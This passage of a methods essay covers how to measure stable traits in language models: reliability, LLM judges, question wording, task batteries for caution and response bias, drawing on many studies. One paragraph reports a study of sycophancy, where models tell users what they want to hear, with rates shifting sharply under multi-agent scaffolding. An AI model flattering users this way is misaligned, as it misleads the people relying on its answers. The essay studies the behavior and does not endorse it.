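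The agent built on Llama-405B scored .348 across repeated attempts at the same bug but .071 across all its attempts, and two smaller Llama agents showed the same drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored .807 across repeated attempts at the same bug and .833 across all its attempts, so it worked in much the same way on every bug. All six models are old, from 2024 and early 2025.

These figures are weak evidence about traits. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the twelve features directly, all six agents scored between .28 and .54 across tasks, and the large gap between the Claude and Llama agents disappeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower for consistency on the same bug (.564) than across bugs (.766), perhaps because only 60 bugs had enough repeated attempts. The measure also compares each agent only with itself. If one bug needs more editing than another, every agent will look inconsistent, even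 if their rank order stays the same.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared rank orders. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, assigning urgency levels to patients and investing a portfolio. In each task the respondent rated the danger from 0 to 100 and then acted, and the researchers sorted the actions into five levels from cautious to bold. They measured risk attitude as the average boldness over the whole range of perceived danger, which separates a model that knowingly takes a risk from one that fails to notice it.

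Most models chose consistently when they faced identical conditions 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always made the same choice at a given level of perceived danger, while Grok 4 made its most common choice about 80 percent of the time. Each model then did 100 varied trials per task. The models ranked identically by boldness in the triage and investing tasks (a rank correlation of 1.00), but their ranking in the drone task correlated only .33 with either. Grok 4 caused the whole discrepancy because it was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

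Without Grok 4, the other five models had the same order in all three tasks. Dropping a model after seeing the results is questionable, but even with the freedom to drop any one of the six, chance would produce this agreement less than once in 2,000 times. This is good evidence that some models have a risk attitude that holds across quite different tasks, though it comes from only six models, all from 2025 and since superseded. The models did not keep the same order across tasks on a separate measure, how sharply they reacted to rising danger.

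### Wordings

Question wording and order also introduce errors into the self-report score. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues studied these errors in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a test framework called PERSIST to collect more than two million responses. They gave open models of many sizes a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with the questions in 250 random orders and in 100 paraphrased versions. Most experiments used a temperature of zero.

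Answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, though larger models generally gave steadier answers. Rewriting the items to suit language models made no clear difference, and letting models reason before answering usually made their answers less steady. Many of the models are old, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 from 2024. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are from 2025 and were tested only in the reasoning experiment.

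Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the basis for consistent behavior, but a standard deviation of 0.3 is not enough to support that. This standard deviation is for answers to a single question, and a Big Five score averages about nine. If the answers shifted independently, the trait score would move by only about 0.1. Whether that is a lot depends on how far apart the models are. If their trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, an error of 0.1 leaves a reliability of .96, but if they have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability is .50. Some of the movement may also be common to all models, in which case it doesn't affect their ranking. But if a question order pushes all nine answers the same way, averaging over items will not remove the error. A researcher can easily reduce this error by giving the questionnaire in many orders and wordings and averaging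 the results.

Adding items is a poor substitute for adding wrappers, the text placed around each item. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows this in a neighboring field. It studies probes, which read a property off a model's internal activity, so it measures neither self-reports nor behavior. The model accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the probe scores. Reliability with one wrapper was .018, and unlimited items would have raised it only to .021, while unlimited wrappers would have raised it to .541.

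Variance between prompt setups is signal if each setup is treated as a separate respondent, but error if the respondents are the models themselves. Anand's 42 "systems" were 14 models with three prompt setups each. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 56 percent of the variance between systems came from differences between setups of the same model.

### Judges

If one LLM judge scores every response, adding tasks cannot reduce the model-by-judge error, because that error depends only on the number of judges. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability approaches a ceiling of M / (M + MJ).

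Anand measured this ceiling with nine judges that scored answers from 0 to 5 on questions from four sets. For a single judge, the ceiling ranged from .60 to .79 across the sets. Three of the nine, including an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, were there only to probe differences between judges. With only the other six, all current when Anand ran the study, the single-judge ceilings rose to between .80 and .93. The lowest was .798, for MT-Bench, so one judge could not reach .80 there with any number of questions, but five judges could with 30. These were ratings of general quality. Ratings of politeness or caution would also have a ceiling, but it could be much higher or lower.

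The form of the question may matter more than the number of judges. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, they agreed closely enough to raise the ceiling for one judge to .986, though this part of the study covered only 11 systems. A system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first, so a researcher has to show each pair in both orders.

Rerunning the same judge does not test its quality. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave exactly the same scores both times, for a reliability of 1.000. A judge that always scored responses by their length would have the same reliability.

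Adding judges does not remove an error they all share. If every judge favors long answers, differences in length add to the measured variance between models. In Anand's data, answer length explained 13 to 17 percent of the variance between systems on the public question sets. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and their combined ratings were an even worse guide to which classes learned more than their individual ratings were. A shared bias is more harmful if it also affects the self-reports, because it can then create a correlation between trait and behavior where none exists.

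### If-then patterns

Averaging over tasks also erases stable patterns of variation across situations, which is where Mischel came to look for consistency. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed an explanation for these patterns. In their theory, people differ in how readily beliefs, expectations, feelings and goals come to mind, and in how these connect to one another and to features of the situation. Each person's behavior therefore varies predictably, so that she does X in situation A but Y in situation B.

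A language model could have such patterns even if nothing like this theory is true of it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The models answered the same questions directly and through software that split each question among several copies of the model, usually without the answer options. On average, the software changed the rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.2 percentage points. But this average hid large changes in opposite directions, with the rate falling by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rising by 18.8 for Llama 4.

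Prompted personalities also vary with the situation. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the Big Five traits conveyed by a model's dialogue changed with its assigned role and speaking style, even when the personality prompt stayed the same.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, Grok 4 appeared bold in navigation and cautious in medicine and finance, but one task of each kind is too few to establish this if-then pattern. Grok 4's choices were also the least repeatable of any model's. The drone task measured boldness indirectly, by comparing how often the model moved forward with how often it corrected for the wind, so a model that was merely bad at correcting for wind would have looked bold. If Grok 4 is really bold in navigation, it should also be bold in new navigation tasks that measure boldness differently.

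This suggests splitting the model-by-task variance again, into a part due to the kind of situation and a part due to the particular task. Suppose that, of the .50 in the earlier example, .30 depends on whether a task is competitive or cooperative and .20 is specific to the task. A researcher runs five tasks of each kind, ten times each. The overall average has a reliability of .54, well below the earlier .79, because the ten tasks sample only two kinds of situation. The difference between a model's competitive and cooperative scores, which is its if-then pattern, is measured more reliably, at .87.

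In the research that Funder cites, people's general levels of behavior were much more stable than their individual patterns. If models resemble people in this respect, averages may still be safer to rely on. That resemblance shouldn't be assumed, and a second set of tasks of the same kinds would show whether a given pattern recurs.

### When model-by-task variance is error

Whether model-by-task variance counts as error depends on what the researcher claims. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains this for essay scores. A student's particular strength on one topic is part of what the score should measure if the examiner cares only about the topics on the test, which are then called "fixed". It is error if those topics stand for all the topics the examiner might have set.

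In the example with 100 runs of one task, the reliability is .28 if the task stands for others like it and above .99 if it is the only task of interest. A company that will use a model only to handle refund requests should test it on refund requests, many times and in many wordings, and can ignore how it negotiates salaries. A researcher who says that a model is agreeable is making a claim that covers untested situations, so the model-by-task variance counts as error and the right reliability is .28.

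Decisions about releasing a model fall between these cases, because developers know some of its future uses but not all. Gringras estimated a reliability of .251 for a composite of four safety benchmarks, with a confidence interval from 0 to .879. The study included too few models to show whether the composite is useless or very good. Gringras advises against basing a release decision on it and recommends testing each model in the specific setup in which people will use it. For a trait study, a reasonable equivalent is to publish the composite with the average for each kind of task, so that readers can look up the kind they care about.

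## Choosing, scoring and combining the tasks

Researchers make most of the important decisions about a task battery before testing the models. Tasks picked because they were easy to find may miss much of the trait. Keeping tasks because they agree with the questionnaire will produce agreement even where none exists. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation with self-report scores last.

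### Defining the trait and sampling situations

The definition has to specify which acts count, and researchers already disagree about this for risk. Economists usually mean variation in monetary outcomes, while psychologists and clinicians often mean behavior that could do harm, as Frey, Pedroni and colleagues point out in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). A model that declines a fair coin flip for $50 is cautious in the economists' sense, while checking a drug dose twice is cautious in the psychologists' sense. These two kinds of caution may be facets (narrower parts) of one trait, or they may be largely unrelated. A researcher who wants a single caution score needs tasks for both and a separate average for each.

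Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the same advice after reviewing 445 language-model benchmarks, 61 percent of which target something with several components. Developers took test items only from readily available data in 12 percent of the benchmarks, and used any random sampling in only 17 percent. The paper gives the example of exam questions meant for students without calculators. These questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show how a model would handle larger numbers.

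A battery of only economic games has a similar weakness, since a model may treat a game with stated payoffs differently from a customer's complaint. Researchers can reduce this problem by listing the features that vary across situations where the trait could show, then drawing tasks from as many combinations as possible. For caution, the features might be whether the model advises or acts, who bears the loss, and whether anyone can undo it. Investigators still decide for themselves which acts belong together, as Allport complained, but the list makes their decision explicit, and correlations between tasks can later prove it wrong.

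### Tasks on which every model behaves alike

Almost every driver stops at a red light, so watching drivers there doesn't help distinguish bold ones from careful ones. Watching them at a yellow light reveals more. The red light is one of the strong situations mentioned earlier, and a prompt can be one too if its instructions prescribe the act or if one answer is so plainly right that every model gets the top score. Such a task can still show that models meet a minimum standard, but it can't help rank them.

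Human judgment is a poor guide to which prompts are strong for models. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 requests for advice derived from questionnaire items. For each request, they also asked ten people which of two actions they preferred. Where people split about evenly, a model still gave the same advice in more than 91 percent of its repeated answers, on average, and answers pooled from ten different models agreed more than 83 percent of the time. A dilemma that divides people can therefore be a fairly strong prompt for models, drawing the same answer from most of them, though 83 percent agreement leaves room for some to differ.

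The reverse also happens. In one request, a user had five minutes left to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had checked neither their work schedule nor their savings. All ten people said to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking. The only reliable way to find strong situations for models is to run the tasks on a few models that will not be in the main study.

Researchers need a separate rule for scoring refusals. If they count a refusal as a cautious act, the composite will partly measure how often safety training makes a model decline. If they leave out refusals without reporting it, each model's score will be based on a different set of tasks. Taubenfeld and colleagues told models to commit to one action and gave their LLM judge a separate "neutral" category for responses in which the model declined. It is better to rewrite or remove a task that many models refuse in the pilot.

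*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) removes any item whose scores have a standard deviation of .01 or less across models. This excludes only items on which models score almost identically, and a higher threshold could be reasonable for a trait battery. But the filter should use only the behavior scores, not the questionnaire scores.

### Directions, scales and weights

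Before seeing any results, the researcher should write down whether a high score on each task means more or less of the trait. The direction is easy to get wrong. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which compares questionnaire scores with behavior on five tasks, a high score on the "epistemic honesty" task means more overconfidence and therefore less honesty.

Choosing the tasks' scoring directions after seeing the results can produce a large correlation from noise. Suppose scores on 20 tasks and a questionnaire are pure noise in a sample of 30 models. If the researcher reverses the scoring of every task that correlates negatively with the questionnaire, the tasks will correlate about .15 with it on average, and their composite will correlate about .56. If a task correlates negatively with the questionnaire when scored in the direction fixed beforehand, the researcher should report the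 negative correlation, and should correct a scoring mistake only for a reason that doesn't depend on the questionnaire.

The battery should also mix tasks in which a larger number indicates more of the trait with tasks in which it indicates less. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, adapted two laboratory tasks for four small open models. In one, the model turns over cards for points until it stops or hits a losing card. In the other, it pumps up a balloon that pays more with each pump until it bursts. A larger number means more risk in both tasks. The researchers changed the models' internal activity in directions derived from instructions such as to flip as many cards as possible, and the models took more risk. When they removed surface cues from these directions, including a general preference for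 larger quantities, only 32 percent of the effect on behavior remained. A model that simply favors larger numbers would appear risk-seeking on both tasks, but not on a task in which the larger number is the cautious choice.

Standardizing keeps a task with widely spread scores from dominating the composite. Converting every score to a range of 1 to 5, as in *The Personality Illusion*, makes profiles easier to read but doesn't prevent this. If models run from 1.5 to 4.5 on one task and from 2.9 to 3.1 on another, the second task will hardly affect the differences between their averages. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes this, but it also magnifies noise on a task where models barely differ, so the strong situations have to be removed first. Standardized scores also change whenever someone adds a model to the sample. A researcher who wants to score later models can fix each task's mean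 and standard deviation using a reference set of models and publish them.

The simplest composite gives every task equal weight. The main alternative is a factor model, which explains the correlations between tasks by a few unobserved variables, called factors. It estimates how strongly each task reflects each factor, so tasks that reflect the trait more strongly can get more weight. The gain is usually small. Suppose four of eight tasks correlate .60 with the trait, the other four correlate .30, and the tasks have nothing else in common. The equally weighted composite correlates .82 with the trait, and the best possible weights raise this to .85. A researcher with 30 language models has to estimate those weights from noisy correlations and may well do worse than with equal weights.

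Equal weights need one adjustment if the battery has more tasks for one kind of situation than for another. Averaging scores within each kind first, and then across kinds, gives each kind the same weight.

### Correlations between tasks, and tasks held back

The researcher checks only at this stage whether the tasks belong together, by correlating each one with the average of the others. A task that correlates negatively with the rest may be scored in the wrong direction or may not measure the trait, and the researcher can often tell which by reading the responses. With 30 models, the observed correlation can easily be −.30 when the true correlation is zero, so one negative correlation is weak grounds for removing a task.

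Any such repair fits the battery to the models at hand. The researcher should therefore set aside some tasks from each kind of situation before the analysis and make every decision about dropping, rewording or weighting without them. If the tasks correlate .20 with each other, a composite of eight retained tasks should correlate about .58 with a composite of four held-back ones. A much lower figure would suggest that the retained tasks share something that other tasks for the trait don't. Models need a similar split, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* describes choosing informative items with some models and then testing the choice on others. Unpublished held-back tasks also help if the rest of the battery ends up in training data.

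### ActTraitBench

For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead used people to decide which tasks to keep. They wrote scenarios for the BFI-2, a questionnaire that divides each Big Five trait into three facets. In the scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, the respondent is buying a plain but well-made metal cup for 99 points. An "artistic upgrade" would make it more beautiful but no more useful. The respondent states the most they would pay for the upgrade, from 0 to 99 points, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4, as LLM judge, scores the response from 1 to 5, using both the number and the explanation.

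Yang and colleagues gave the scenarios and the questionnaire to people in China and calculated rank correlations (ρ) between the two. When a scenario's correlation with its facet was not statistically significant, they rewrote or replaced the scenario and collected new data. After three rounds, they had 11 scenarios for 11 of the 15 facets.

| Facet | Trait | People | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productiveness | Conscientiousness | 94 | .54 |
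| Sociability | Extraversion | 94 | .53 |
| Organization | Conscientiousness | 47 | .41 |
| Aesthetic sensitivity | Openness | 94 | .41 |
| Curiosity | Openness | 94 | .36 |
| Assertiveness | Extraversion | 94 | .36 |
| Depression | Neuroticism | 94 | .33 |
| Anxiety | Neuroticism | 94 | .32 |
| Volatility | Neuroticism | 47 | .30 |
| Compassion | Agreeableness | 94 | .28 |
| Trust | Agreeableness | 94 | .21 |

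Scenario scores averaged by trait correlated between .38 and .56 with the matching questionnaire score, and most correlations with other traits were low. On 200 responses, the judge gave the same score as the median of four human raters 64 percent of the time and came within one point 98.5 percent of the time.

The selection makes some of these correlations look stronger than they are. A correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant with 94 people and about .29 with 47, so trust and volatility only just passed. With 94 people, a scenario whose true correlation is .15 passes about 30 percent of the time, and its observed correlation then averages about .27. If rewriting the scenario doesn't change its true correlation, three attempts raise the chance of passing to about two thirds. Selection cannot explain correlations above .50 in 94 people, and a rewritten scenario may be better than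 the original. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend testing the final set on new participants.

They then gave the scenarios and the questionnaire to 14 models in separate conversations, three times each at temperature zero. To put both measures on one scale, they replaced each judge score with the human questionnaire score at the same percentile. A response at the 80th percentile of judge scores received the 80th-percentile questionnaire score for that facet. Their "knowledge-decision gap" is the squared difference between a model's questionnaire score and its behavior score, averaged over the five traits and the three runs.

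The gap for people was .445, a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. Eleven of the 14 models had larger gaps, up to 2.170 for MiniMax-M2.5. The human figure is a modest standard, because imperfect measurement alone can produce a gap that large. If questionnaire and behavior scores each had a standard deviation of .65 and correlated .47, the average squared difference would be .45.

The gap between questionnaire and behavior scores depends heavily on how extreme a model's self-description is. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the lowest gap, .189. Its five questionnaire scores were between 3.00 and 3.17, near the midpoint of the scale, and most of its behavior scores were close to that. Yang and colleagues warn that such a gap is not a sign of a consistent personality. A model that always answered 3 on both measures would have a gap of zero. The four models with the largest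 gaps rated themselves above 4.4 on agreeableness and conscientiousness and below 2 on neuroticism, while their behavior scores on these traits stayed between about 2.5 and 4.

Yang and colleagues average the squared differences between self-reports and decisions run by run. This counts random variation as inconsistency, because the result equals the squared average difference plus the variance of the difference across runs. They chose this method because averaging first could hide errors. A model whose self-report is one point too high in one run and one point too low in the next would seem perfectly consistent. That is a good reason if the aim is to measure how far a user can rely on a self-description in one conversation. But a trait is a claim about average behavior. Also, the questionnaire and the scenarios ran in separate conversations, so the first self-report is no more closely connected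 to the first set of decisions than to the second.

The choice makes little difference for these models. Squaring the differences between the published averages instead lowers the gap by at most .14, and MiniMax-M2.5 still has a gap of 2.08. The same calculation gives .014 for people, but that is no fairer a standard, because averaging over 94 different people also cancels real differences between what each person reports and what they do. Reporting the average difference and the variance between runs separately would satisfy both sides.

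A bigger problem is that a task validated in people may not be valid for models. Testing a task on people first shows that it can register the trait in someone. Without that evidence, a critic could blame any null result in models on a bad task. But a person who pays for a beautiful cup and reports a love of art is drawing on the same tastes both times, while a model's choices and self-reports may have no such common source. Yang and colleagues list as an assumption that validity in people carries over to models.

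Across the 14 models, their published averages for questionnaire and behavior scores correlate .45 for conscientiousness, .07 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. The mean correlation is −.03, compared with .38 to .56 in people. The models did differ in behavior, with standard deviations of .31 to .41 points, so strong situations don't fully explain the low correlations. With only 14 models, nine of them from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, each correlation is very uncertain, and even .45 is compatible with zero. Each trait also has only two or three scenarios. If these correlate .20 with each other, the behavior scores have a reliability of only .33 to .43. The scenarios are promising material for a larger battery, but their validity in models is unproven.

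Two further experiments show that the gap depends on the conversation. When seven models answered the questionnaire and the scenarios in one conversation, their average gap fell from .890 to .419. Yang and colleagues kept the two in separate conversations in the main study because a model's earlier answers could influence its later decisions. In the other experiment, the average gap fell by 21 percent when a prompt asked models to name their traits, work out which ones mattered in the situation and plan a consistent action. Both results may show only that models can match a self-description when the conversation draws attention to it.

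### Why laboratory tasks can make poor trait measures

A researcher could borrow famous tasks from psychology, which come with decades of results, instead of writing scenarios. But many of these tasks measure individual differences poorly in people.

Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a set of 39 risk-taking measures: 22 questionnaire scales, eight scales on real activities such as smoking and gambling, and nine scores from behavioral tasks, including the card and balloon tasks. On average, the questionnaire scales correlated .20 with each other, the behavioral scores correlated only .08 with each other, and questionnaire scales correlated .06 with behavioral scores. The questionnaires and reported activities shared a general factor of risk preference that was very stable over six months (.85), but it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks.

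By the composite formula, averaging all nine behavioral scores would raise the correlation with one questionnaire scale from .06 to about .14, and averaging an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it to about .21. Pooling all 22 questionnaire scales as well would give about .29. Averaging helps here, but much less than in Epstein's diaries, because the tasks have little in common.

Noise explains only part of the low correlation between tasks. In the 109 people who returned after six months, behavioral scores correlated .46 with their earlier values, compared with .68 for questionnaire scales. Correcting the correlation of .08 between tasks for a reliability of .46 raises it to .17. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also finds behavioral measures considerably less stable than questionnaires.

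Frey and colleagues suggest that people form preferences on the spot, depending on each task's format and framing, and that the usual payments may be too small to engage them. But questionnaires may agree with each other because people fill them all in with the same habits and the same flattering view of themselves. The questionnaires also correlated with reported smoking, drinking and gambling (.13 on average), but those reports came from the same people.

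Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, identify another reason why established tasks can be poor measures of individual differences. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it, which is easiest to demonstrate when people differ little in its size, but ranking people reliably requires large differences between them. In the Stroop task, people name the color in which a word appears and are slower when the word names a different color. When a group of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt. Yet when Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart, the reliability of individual students' slowdowns was only .60 in one sample and .66 in another. Across the main scores from seven such tasks, reliability ranged from 0 to .82, while an impulsivity questionnaire in the same samples reached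 .70 to .91.

Subtracting one condition from another is often responsible for low reliability. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the symbols around it, and the score is how much they slow down when the surrounding arrows point the other way. In the first sample, reaction times with matching arrows had a reliability of .74, and the slowdown had a reliability of .40. Leaving aside overall changes between sessions, these figures imply that differences between students in reaction time had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, with a measurement error of 24. For the slowdown, the standard deviation was about 12 milliseconds and the error 15. The subtraction removed most of the variation between students but much less of the error.

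Measuring how much more often a model gives in after a user objects also means subtracting one condition from another. Language models have an advantage here because thousands of runs can reduce the run-to-run noise in both conditions. But extra runs cannot increase the differences between models, which may be small. Sun and colleagues found that the risk attitudes of their six models covered only a narrow part of the range seen among 100 people.

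The evidence on whether risk tasks agree better in models than in people is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that five of the six models kept the same order across three tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues used a model's choices on the card or balloon task to find directions in its internal activity. Shifting the activity along these directions strongly changed the model's risk-taking on that task but had only 7 percent as much effect on the other. This is a different test from ranking several models, and the four models were small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two tasks measure the same thing just because psychologists use both to measure risk.

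### An example: a battery for caution

The following unvalidated battery illustrates the steps above. Caution here means giving up some expected gain to reduce a possible loss when either choice would be defensible, so refusing harmful requests does not count.

| Kind of situation | Task | Raw score | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | Price a gamble | Highest price offered, divided by the expected winnings | Less caution |
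| Stated odds | Insure against a loss | Highest premium offered, divided by the expected loss | More caution |
| Step-by-step choices | Turn over cards that earn points until a losing card appears | Cards the model plans to turn | Less caution |
| Step-by-step choices | Sample two unknown lotteries before choosing one | Number of free draws | More caution |
| Decisions about other people | Advise users on offers that are about to expire | Share of replies that recommend accepting now | Less caution |
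| Decisions about other people | Assign urgency to borderline patients | Average urgency, where 5 is most urgent | More caution |
| Acting for a user | Invest the user's savings | Share in the most volatile asset | Less caution |
| Acting for a user | Clear out old files | Share of runs with a backup or check before deletion | More caution |

Several tasks adapt existing material. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a prompt for pricing gambles, in which the model starts with $100 and states the most it would pay for given chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing. The card and sampling tasks come from the set that Frey and colleagues used. The patients and investments come from Sun and colleagues, and the expiring offers come from Taubenfeld and colleagues.

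Each kind of situation has one task where a higher number means more caution and one where it means less, so a model that favors large numbers looks more cautious on some tasks and less cautious on others. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) notes that this balance is still uncommon and that researchers widely use questionnaires and behavioral tasks keyed in one direction only. The researcher reverses the four "less caution" scores, standardizes all eight, averages the two in each kind of situation and then averages the four results. The researcher leaves a second set of four tasks, one of each kind, out of the analysis until the end.

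If the eight tasks correlate .20 with each other, the composite has a reliability of .67. If they correlate only .08, as the behavioral scores did in people, the reliability falls to .41, and reaching .67 would take 23 tasks. If the two tasks about other people correlate well with each other but not with the gambles, two separate scores would describe the models better than one.

The researcher would probably drop some of these tasks after a pilot. Strong models may calculate the expected value of a gamble and offer exactly that, which would make the pricing task an arithmetic problem with one right answer. They may also all rate borderline patients as urgent. In the patient and investment tasks, the researcher should also collect danger ratings, as Sun and colleagues did, to distinguish boldness from a failure to notice the danger.

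## Response bias that averaging does not remove

Averaging removes only errors that differ from task to task. Suppose a model tends to pick larger numbers or the second option, and this habit raises its score on every task in a battery. The habit then raises the composite by as much as it raises a single task score, however many tasks there are. It also makes the composite look reliable, because models with the habit score high on every task. The caution battery therefore mixes task directions, so that the same habit raises some task scores and lowers others.

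Such a habit is a response bias, a tendency to favor one end of a scale or one option regardless of content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* describes an early sign of it in questionnaires, where models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

### Separating trait from bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff treat every answer as a sum of trait, bias and noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, their response model is:

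answer = 3 ± (trait − 3) + bias + noise

The sign is plus for forward-keyed items, where agreement counts toward the trait, and minus for reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model has an agreeableness of 4 and a bias of 0.5. Without noise, it answers 4.5 to "I am considerate of other people's feelings" and 2.5 to "I start quarrels". Half the difference between the answers is 1, which is how far the model's agreeableness is above the midpoint of 3. The average of the answers is 3.5, which is above the midpoint by 0.5, the size of the bias.

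Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a whole sample by averaging each respondent's raw answers separately for the forward and reverse items, then correlating the two averages across respondents. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and bias moves them in the same direction, so the correlation, *r*, is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. With enough items to average out the noise, bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the remaining variance.

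Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. In people, the correlation between average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items ranged from −.69 for agreeableness to −.82 for neuroticism, while in models it ranged from +.61 for agreeableness to +.81 for extraversion. Bias therefore accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items, but without them the models' correlations still range from +.55 to +.74.

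A large share for bias can mean that the models have strong biases or that they hardly differ in the trait. Both seem true here, since the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also found little difference between models in a much larger sample. Across 244 models from 49 families, differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in Big Five questionnaire scores.

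Some of what looks like bias could also be misreading. If an agreeable model overlooks the reversal in "I start quarrels" and agrees, its forward and reverse averages rise together, and the test counts its agreeableness as bias. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which used models as survey respondents, found that for several models, answers to forward items were close to human answers and nearly all the excess agreement came from reversed items. Meyer and colleagues dropped reverse items with words such as "not" to test whether negation was the cause, and the correlations barely changed. Reverse items without a negation could still confuse a model, but misread statements can't explain a similar bias in choices between gambles.

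### Behavioral tasks are affected too

The second part of the study added 24 measures of risk preference that Frey and colleagues had given to 1,507 people, which brought the total to 29 instruments with the five Big Five scales. Some instruments were keyed entirely in one direction, some had equal numbers of forward and reverse items, and the rest fell in between. For each instrument, Meyer and colleagues reversed the answers to the reverse-keyed items, as is standard, and calculated the average correlation between items across models.

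If a trait drives the answers, the average correlation between items should not depend much on how many items are reversed. In the models, it depended almost entirely on the share of reversed items (r = −.95, compared with −.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' average correlation between items was .61, and the usual reliability coefficient reached .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero.

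The relationship held in ten variants of the procedure, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. The variants changed whether the model saw earlier items, how the researchers read its answer and whether the scale ran backwards. The relationship was about as strong in models above 7.5 billion parameters as in smaller ones.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioral tasks do not avoid response bias, and that models were if anything more biased on them than on questionnaires. There is less evidence for this than for the bias on questionnaires, because only three of the 29 instruments are behavioral tasks, all of which involve choosing between gambles. In one of the three, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble was about gains or losses. A respondent who is cautious with gains and bold with losses, as people often are, would pick the same position every time without preferring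 it.

### Twenty tasks, keyed one way or both

Suppose the trait has a variance of .15 across a sample of models, response bias has a variance of .85, and the noise on each task has a variance of 1. These shares of trait and bias are close to what Meyer and colleagues found. Averaging 20 tasks keyed in the same direction keeps all of the trait and bias variance but only a twentieth of the noise variance, so the composite's variance is .15 + .85 + .05 = 1.05. About 95 percent of that variance is systematic, but the composite's correlation with the trait is only √(.15/1.05) = .38. An unlimited number of tasks would raise the correlation to just .39.

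Suppose ten of the 20 tasks are keyed the other way. After the researcher reverses those scores, the bias counts positively in ten tasks and negatively in the other ten, so it cancels. The variance of the composite is .15 + .05 = .20, and its correlation with the trait is √(.15/.20) = .87.

| Reversed tasks out of 20 | Average inter-task correlation | Reliability by the Spearman-Brown formula | Correlation with the trait |
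|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .95 | .38 |
| 4 | .21 | .84 | .54 |
| 8 | .07 | .60 | .80 |
| 10 | .05 | .53 | .87 |

As the battery becomes more balanced, it measures the trait better, but its apparent reliability falls. A researcher who dropped tasks that correlate poorly with the rest to maximize reliability would tend to drop the reversed ones and end up with a worse measure.

The Spearman-Brown figure for the balanced battery is also too low. It is .53, but two such batteries would correlate .75 with each other. The formula underestimates this correlation because bias makes oppositely keyed tasks correlate negatively, which lowers the average inter-task correlation even though the bias cancels in the composite. The effect is larger in short batteries. With the same variances, a composite of six balanced tasks would correlate .69 with the trait, even though the average inter-task correlation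 would be −.01, which would seem to show that the tasks have nothing in common.

The remedy is to average the tasks in pairs, one of each direction, before correlating them. In this example two pairs correlate .23, and the Spearman-Brown formula applied to ten pairs gives the correct .75. Whether a set of tasks belongs together should be judged from correlations between such pairs.

For the same reason, the study's reliability coefficient of −.52 on one balanced behavioral task shows strong bias but doesn't show that the trait is absent. The distortion is small on the long Big Five scales, which have at least 24 items in each direction, so low correlations between items there are better evidence that the models differ little in the trait.

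### How to balance a behavioral task

When a problem has two options, the researcher gives it twice and swaps their order. Suppose option A is $50 for certain and option B is a coin flip for $110. In the second version, A is the coin flip and B is the $50. A cautious model answers A and then B. A model biased toward the first option answers A both times, which counts as one cautious choice and one risky choice, so its score is in the middle.

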